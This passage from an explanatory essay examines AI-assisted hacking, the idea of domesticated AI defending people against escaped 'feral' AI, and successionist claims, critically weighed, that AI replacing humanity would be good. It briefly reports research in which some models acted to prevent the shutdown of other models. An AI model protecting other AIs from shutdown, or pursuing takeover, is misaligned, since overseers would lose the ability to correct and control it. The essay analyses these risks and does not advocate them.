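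Attacks by people who use AI rose sharply in late 2026. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate was roughly eight times that of the spring, and AI probably played a part in many of the breaches. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also saw a marked rise, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). But the centre added that the attacks were faster and cheaper versions of familiar ones, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The centre's assessment supports Boudry, at least for now.

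AI has also made it much easier to find security flaws in software. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 for the year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of flaws. Even at a steady percentage, the number of exploited flaws rises with the total, and 1.4 per cent of 100,000 is 1,400, more than twice the same share of the 2025 total.

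Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone then fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could secure their software before others had anything similar. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. By November, Anthropic's public list marked 217 as fixed, and the company had reported 4,866 more to the people responsible for the software, so only about 4 per cent of the total had a confirmed fix.

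Large companies can repair flaws faster. Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 in October, more than in any full year before 2026, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Much of the world's software depends on small teams or volunteers, who can't work at that speed. Hurried repairs can also break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency in November on work to fix flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026).

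An attacker needs one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to find the flaw, repair it and get every owner to install the repair. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws more than repairing them or installing the repairs. If defenders eventually clear the backlog of unfixed flaws, the same tools could leave software safer than before, but attackers have a good opportunity in the months until then.

### Domesticated AI as a defender

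Boudry expects benign, domesticated AI to help people by competing with feral AI, whereas the mammoths had no intelligent allies. This is his best reply to the gorilla problem because humans would no longer have to match a superintelligence themselves. The defending AI systems would have to match it, and people would have to keep control of those systems.

The defenders would start with large advantages. AI companies and governments own most of the computing power and can use it openly, while a feral AI would have to steal what it used and hide the theft. The strongest models are also privately held, and the best downloadable ones are some months behind. If a feral AI descended from a downloadable model, domesticated systems could probably outthink it at first.

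How long this would last depends partly on how the feral AI got loose. If it was a company's newest model, the defenders might have no better model to use. The defenders might also share its faults, since a flaw in training could affect both the escaped copy and the copies people sent after it. University of California researchers have seen some models act to prevent the shutdown of other models, which is worrying because the defenders would have to shut other AIs down. Training and testing could reduce that tendency, but they would have to happen before the defenders were needed.

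Even a successful defence might leave people depending on AI for their safety. Mountain gorillas depend on humans in a similar way. Rangers guard them against poachers, vets treat their injuries, and their numbers have risen to a little over 1,000, but they have no way to replace a ranger who stops protecting them. People protected by domesticated AI could be much safer than the gorillas if they could still inspect, correct and replace it.

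## The argument that AI is the next step in evolution

Russell and Boudry both assume that it would be bad for humanity to lose control of the future to AI. Successionists disagree. They think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, and they often describe AI as the next stage of evolution. They don't always make clear whether "replace" means that people would die out or that people would lose power but live on, as gorillas have.

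The argument usually combines three claims: AI will take over from humanity, nobody can stop this, and the takeover would be good. The first two don't establish the third. For example, everyone alive today will die and nobody can prevent it, but few people conclude from this that death is good.

### Sutton's four steps

The most prominent scientist to defend succession is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on how machines learn from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps:

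1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, but he allows that the successors might be people who have enhanced themselves with AI, a much milder outcome than the end of humanity.

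The second and third steps look plausible, especially now that AI has proved theorems that people couldn't. The first is weaker, because countries without a common government still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although they would lose far more by giving up advanced AI. The fourth step fits the history of humans and gorillas, but the most intelligent people seldom run human societies, because power also depends on property, weapons and votes. Even if each step had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 66 per cent, which would make succession likely but not inevitable.

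Sutton's account also has little to do with natural selection. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed things. He says living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, as people do when they have children, whereas people will understand the minds they design and so be able to improve them. But developers only partly understand today's AI systems, which resemble children in this respect.

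He is less consistent about whether succession would be good. He told Patel that it could have good or bad outcomes and that he was encouraging people to think positively about it. But in a lecture in Singapore that June, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he called the development of AI an "unalloyed good". In the abstract of a later talk, *The future of AI* (2026), Sutton describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and adds "in which case it should be embraced". Here he draws a conclusion about how people should feel about AI directly from a claim about what will happen.

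Patel pressed Sutton on this point, saying that Russians in the early 1900s had good reason to want change but would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting a revolution. Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor, that most people have never had much control over world events, and that it is presumptuous to insist that the future go our way. These are reasons to be modest about the future, but a modest person can still object to a particular successor.

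At a 2023 discussion in Toronto, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* The large mammals that died out after humans reached the Americas are strong evidence against this.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its launch to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its founding notes, Jezos's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, make all three successionist claims but base them on physics:

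- **It will happen.** The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more useful energy and turns it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. Evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all supposed to be examples of this.
- **It cannot be stopped.** The notes call control from above "practically impossible" in a system as complicated as civilisation. The movement's manifesto is blunter, according to Santiago Cortés in *E/acc rising*, and declares that the engine of technology and capitalism "cannot be stopped".
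- **It is good.** People should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the civilisation need not include humans.

If the universe makes this outcome inevitable, it is unclear why a movement is needed to help bring it about. Jezos could consistently answer that only the timing is uncertain and that delay wastes energy and opportunities, but this answer assumes that the outcome is good.

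Jezos also argues against regulation using a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which relates how fast average fitness rises to how much fitness varies. Suppose half of a population leaves 1.2 copies each and the other half 0.8. The average is 1 and the variance is 0.04. After one generation, the first type makes up 60 per cent of the population, and the average has risen to 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, an increase equal to the variance. More variety does mean faster adaptation here. But the same arithmetic applies to computer viruses, so faster adaptation benefits only people who want what is spreading.

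### What dissipative adaptation shows

Jezos takes the physics from Jeremy England, who studies matter that some outside source keeps supplying with energy, such as chemicals in sunlight. England starts from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. If a process releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, then

P(process) ÷ P(same process in reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A change that releases 10 *kT* of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. The amount of heat therefore indicates how hard it is to undo the change.

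Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used this result to compare two different outcomes from the same starting point. In a simplified case, outcomes A and B have equal energy, and every route to an outcome absorbs the same amount of work, *W*, and gives it off as heat. Then

P(A) ÷ P(B) = [P(A returns to start) ÷ P(B returns to start)] × e^((*W*(A) − *W*(B))/*kT*)

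The chances of returning are calculated with the outside force running backwards, and they reflect how easily the system can move between the start and each outcome. If these chances are equal, the outcome that the system absorbed more work to reach is more likely. England calls this tendency dissipative adaptation. A system that happens to absorb a burst of energy can get over a barrier, and once it has lost that energy as heat, it can't easily get back.

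Jezos's "exponentially favors" corresponds to the last factor, but the first can outweigh it. Suppose A's history absorbs 10 *kT* more than B's, which favours A by a factor of 22,000. If A is also a million times less likely to return to the start, because the barriers on the way to A are so high, then B is about 45 times as likely as A. Marsh (2022) likewise notes in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* that the theory favours a path that absorbs work over its own reverse, but not necessarily over completely different paths.

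*Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) simulated 20 particles that formed and broke springy bonds while a force shook one of the particles. When stretched bonds were harder to break, the particles settled into structures that vibrated in time with the shaking and absorbed more energy than structures formed without shaking. When stretched bonds were easier to break, the structures that absorbed the most energy shattered, and the remaining ones absorbed less than structures formed without shaking. Both results fit England's theory, so the theory alone doesn't predict that matter will get better at capturing energy.

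Absorbing more energy is also different from becoming more intelligent. In Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017), the physicist Sara Walker pointed out that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has been dissipating energy for at least 300 years. She called England's account "necessary but not sufficient" for life because it leaves out how living things process information. England told the magazine that he wasn't claiming to have shown where life came from. He later wrote in Nautilus' *Why Physics Can't Tell Us What Life Is* that nobody can use the basic laws of physics to predict the stock market, which makes it hard to believe that those laws predict the future of capitalism.

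Even living things don't always work better when they burn more energy. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) gives examples from molecular motors, daily body clocks and the senses, all of which can perform worse when they dissipate more energy. An ordinary electric heater gives off about as much heat as 100 human brains. A defender of e/acc could fairly reply that only an intelligent species builds heaters and power stations, but this shows that intelligence can increase energy use, not that physics makes intelligence likely.

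*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay written in response to Jezos, accepts England's mathematics but objects to applying it to the whole universe. The theory describes systems driven from outside, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe is driving it. The Earth is such a system, because the sun supplies it with energy. But the sunlight the Earth absorbs ends up as heat whether it lands on a forest or on bare rock. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as the Earth and has no known life. The comparison isn't exact, because plants change how much light the Earth reflects, but it doesn't suggest that more dissipation leads to more life.

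The essay also argues that someone who wanted to maximise entropy would do best to throw matter into a black hole, and would have no reason to use it to build minds first. The universe's black holes contain more than a billion billion times as much entropy as its stars.

Some scientists defend a broader principle. *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) proposes that evolution favours whichever history dissipates the most energy overall, even if dissipation falls for a while. *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems* (2026) extends a similar principle to society and technology. But if dissipation can fall for an unspecified time, almost any short-term result fits the theory. Even if the principle turned out to be true, it would predict only how much energy the future will use. It would not predict who will be alive or whether their lives will be worth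 living.

### Huxley's reply

Victorians had a similar debate about human society. Some writers argued that competition had produced the higher animals, so governments should let it weed out the weak. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected this in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He said that moral progress comes from "combating" the process that made us, not from imitating it, because people have a moral duty to help those who might not survive natural selection. He granted that moral feelings had evolved, but said that immoral ones had too, and that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does.

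That same month, The Spectator objected that evolution is "as much at work" in producing moral laws as in shaping a falcon's beak. The American philosopher John Dewey gave a similar reply in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that a gardener who pulls up weeds is using one part of nature to change another, not fighting nature as a whole.

Dewey's reply is a good one, but it doesn't help successionists. If evolution produced conscience and gardening, then a law against building superintelligence would be as much a product of evolution as the superintelligence, so going along with evolution is no reason to support one over the other. Jezos argues that our own species would never have appeared if earlier ones had feared their successors. That is true, and people may be glad of it, but our ancestors had no duty to produce us, and they would have had no reason to welcome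 a descendant species that was going to kill them.

### Moore on Spencer

Moore was criticizing Herbert Spencer, the philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". Spencer held that conduct becomes better as it becomes more evolved, meaning more successful at making life longer and fuller. Moore thought Spencer had confused two views. The first is that "better" just means "more evolved", which Moore called the naturalistic fallacy. The second is that more evolved conduct usually brings more pleasure, and pleasure is what makes it good. Spencer did say that life is worth preserving only if it contains more pleasure than pain. But if pleasure is the standard, someone has to check whether evolution really produces more of it.

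If Jezos thinks a larger, more energetic civilisation is good merely because the universe tends towards it, Moore's objection applies. But he also writes of carrying "the light of consciousness" to the stars, which many people would consider worthwhile regardless of where the universe was heading. To rely on that argument, he has to show that the successors would be conscious. He asserts in his notes that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but gives no evidence. England's equations contain no term for consciousness, and customers who want their accounts done will pay for an unconscious program as readily as for a conscious one.

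### Successors worth having

The best case for succession depends on the worth of the successors' minds, not on evolution. Dan Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, argues that the goal of building very advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. The two main qualities he looks for are consciousness and the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. An AI without them would not be worthy, even if its arrival were natural. Faggella thinks the current race between companies is unlikely to produce a worthy successor, so he wants countries to cooperate to slow it down. He and Jezos both accept succession but disagree almost completely about what to do now.

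Someone who values happiness or understanding wherever it occurs should take Faggella seriously. If an artificial mind could have far richer experiences than ours, it would be strange to call those experiences worthless because they happened in silicon. But nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and mistakenly replacing people with unconscious machines might be impossible to reverse. Faggella also moves quickly from creating valuable minds to giving them everything, though parents who think their child is a better person than they are have no obligation to die or give up their house.

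Sutton's second moral argument is about freedom. In the slides for his talk *Creating Human-level AI*, he defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will, and warns that "super-intelligent slaves" would become super-intelligent adversaries. This is a serious concern if AIs come to have wishes that people override. But by his definition, an AI with no contrary wishes isn't a slave, and if it does have them, the obvious remedy is to give it some rights. Sutton himself proposes laws and institutions for sharing power with AIs, and humans could still keep a large share under them.

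### Hanson on drifting values

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who fear AI's values should fear their own descendants just as much. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his Overcoming Bias review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he says their argument proves too much. If nobody can predict what a mind will want after training or selection has changed it, then nobody can predict what our distant descendants will want either. Those descendants will also be much more powerful than anyone who has stayed the same. By this reasoning we should prevent them from existing, which almost nobody believes.

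Part of this argument is clearly right, because small changes in values can add up over many generations. Suppose each generation shares 95 per cent of its parents' values, and the changes are independent. Parents and children would get on fairly well, but after 20 generations only about 36 per cent of the original values would remain. A devout farmer from 1500 might be horrified by a modern city, even if every generation in between had approved of most of what its children did.

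The usual reply is that ordinary change is gradual and that the people it affects mostly endorse it. Parents choose what to teach, children argue back, and both live with the results. A commenter on Hanson's review similarly compared values to an engine. People who understand the engine can redesign it without breaking it, but random changes to the blueprint will almost certainly stop it from working. On this view, change is worrying when nobody is directing it.

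History only partly supports this reply. Conquerors forced new religions on whole peoples, and governments took children from their families to raise them in another culture. But most people now consider these acts wrong for the same reason they would object to an AI imposing its values. Human descendants have also always inherited much the same emotions, including affection for their children and grief for the dead. An AI might not have them, although one trained on human writing could copy some.

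Hanson anticipates the objection about speed and doubts that clock time matters. If AIs think a thousand times faster than people, a year of change could contain a thousand years of their experience, so it might be gradual for them. But people living alongside them would still have only a year, and little chance to understand or influence the change. Hanson also expects that people may have a long time to reward AIs for good behaviour, and that joy is probably common among minds. If he is right on both points, AI's drift would be much less alarming. His comparison with descendants shows that a difference in values isn't enough to make the future a disaster, but it doesn't establish either of these points.

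### Preferring humans because they evolved

Opponents of succession can make the same mistake in reverse. If being the next step in evolution is no reason to welcome AI, then having evolved is no reason to prefer humans, since the malaria parasite evolved too. And if scientists discovered that alien engineers had designed the first humans, it still wouldn't be acceptable to kill anyone.

There are better reasons to side with humans. Billions of people are alive now, with plans and families, and they would lose all of it if AI replaced them. We also know that people are conscious. Evolution is evidence for this, since other people's brains have the same origin and structure as one's own, while an AI that describes its feelings may have learned to do so from human writing. But this is a reason to be unsure whether AI is conscious, and further research could change that.

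The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species. He imagined wise and kindly aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought that any human who supported them would be forgetting which side they were on. Jezos compares attitudes like this to the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. But that belief was a mistake about astronomy, whereas a mother can save her own child first without being mistaken about the child's importance in the universe. Such loyalty can justify refusing to be replaced, but not cruelty to outsiders.

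### Carlsmith on trust in nature

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith traces much of the disagreement about AI to how far people trust what they don't control. In his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, he attributes to Yudkowsky an attitude he calls "deep atheism". Deep atheists believe that nature doesn't care about anyone and that intelligence doesn't make a mind good. Effective accelerationists are close to the opposite extreme, because they trust competition and growing intelligence to produce something worthwhile.

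Carlsmith shares much of the distrust. He recalls Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska for thirteen summers and felt a deep kinship with them, until one killed and ate him. An AI could be far stranger than a bear. But Carlsmith thinks this distrust is hard to limit to AI. The same unplanned process produced both bears and human hearts, so a consistent deep atheist has to wonder whether other people, or even his own future self, can be trusted with great power. Someone who follows this reasoning all the way may decide, as tyrants do, that the only safe course is to control everything himself.

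Treadwell's trust in nature seems to have killed him, and total distrust would make it hard to live with anyone. Carlsmith is drawn to the ways people with different values already share a world, such as tolerance, respect for boundaries and fair bargaining, and he hopes people can extend some of them to AIs. But those habits developed mostly among people of roughly equal strength, and nobody knows whether a much more powerful AI would keep to them.
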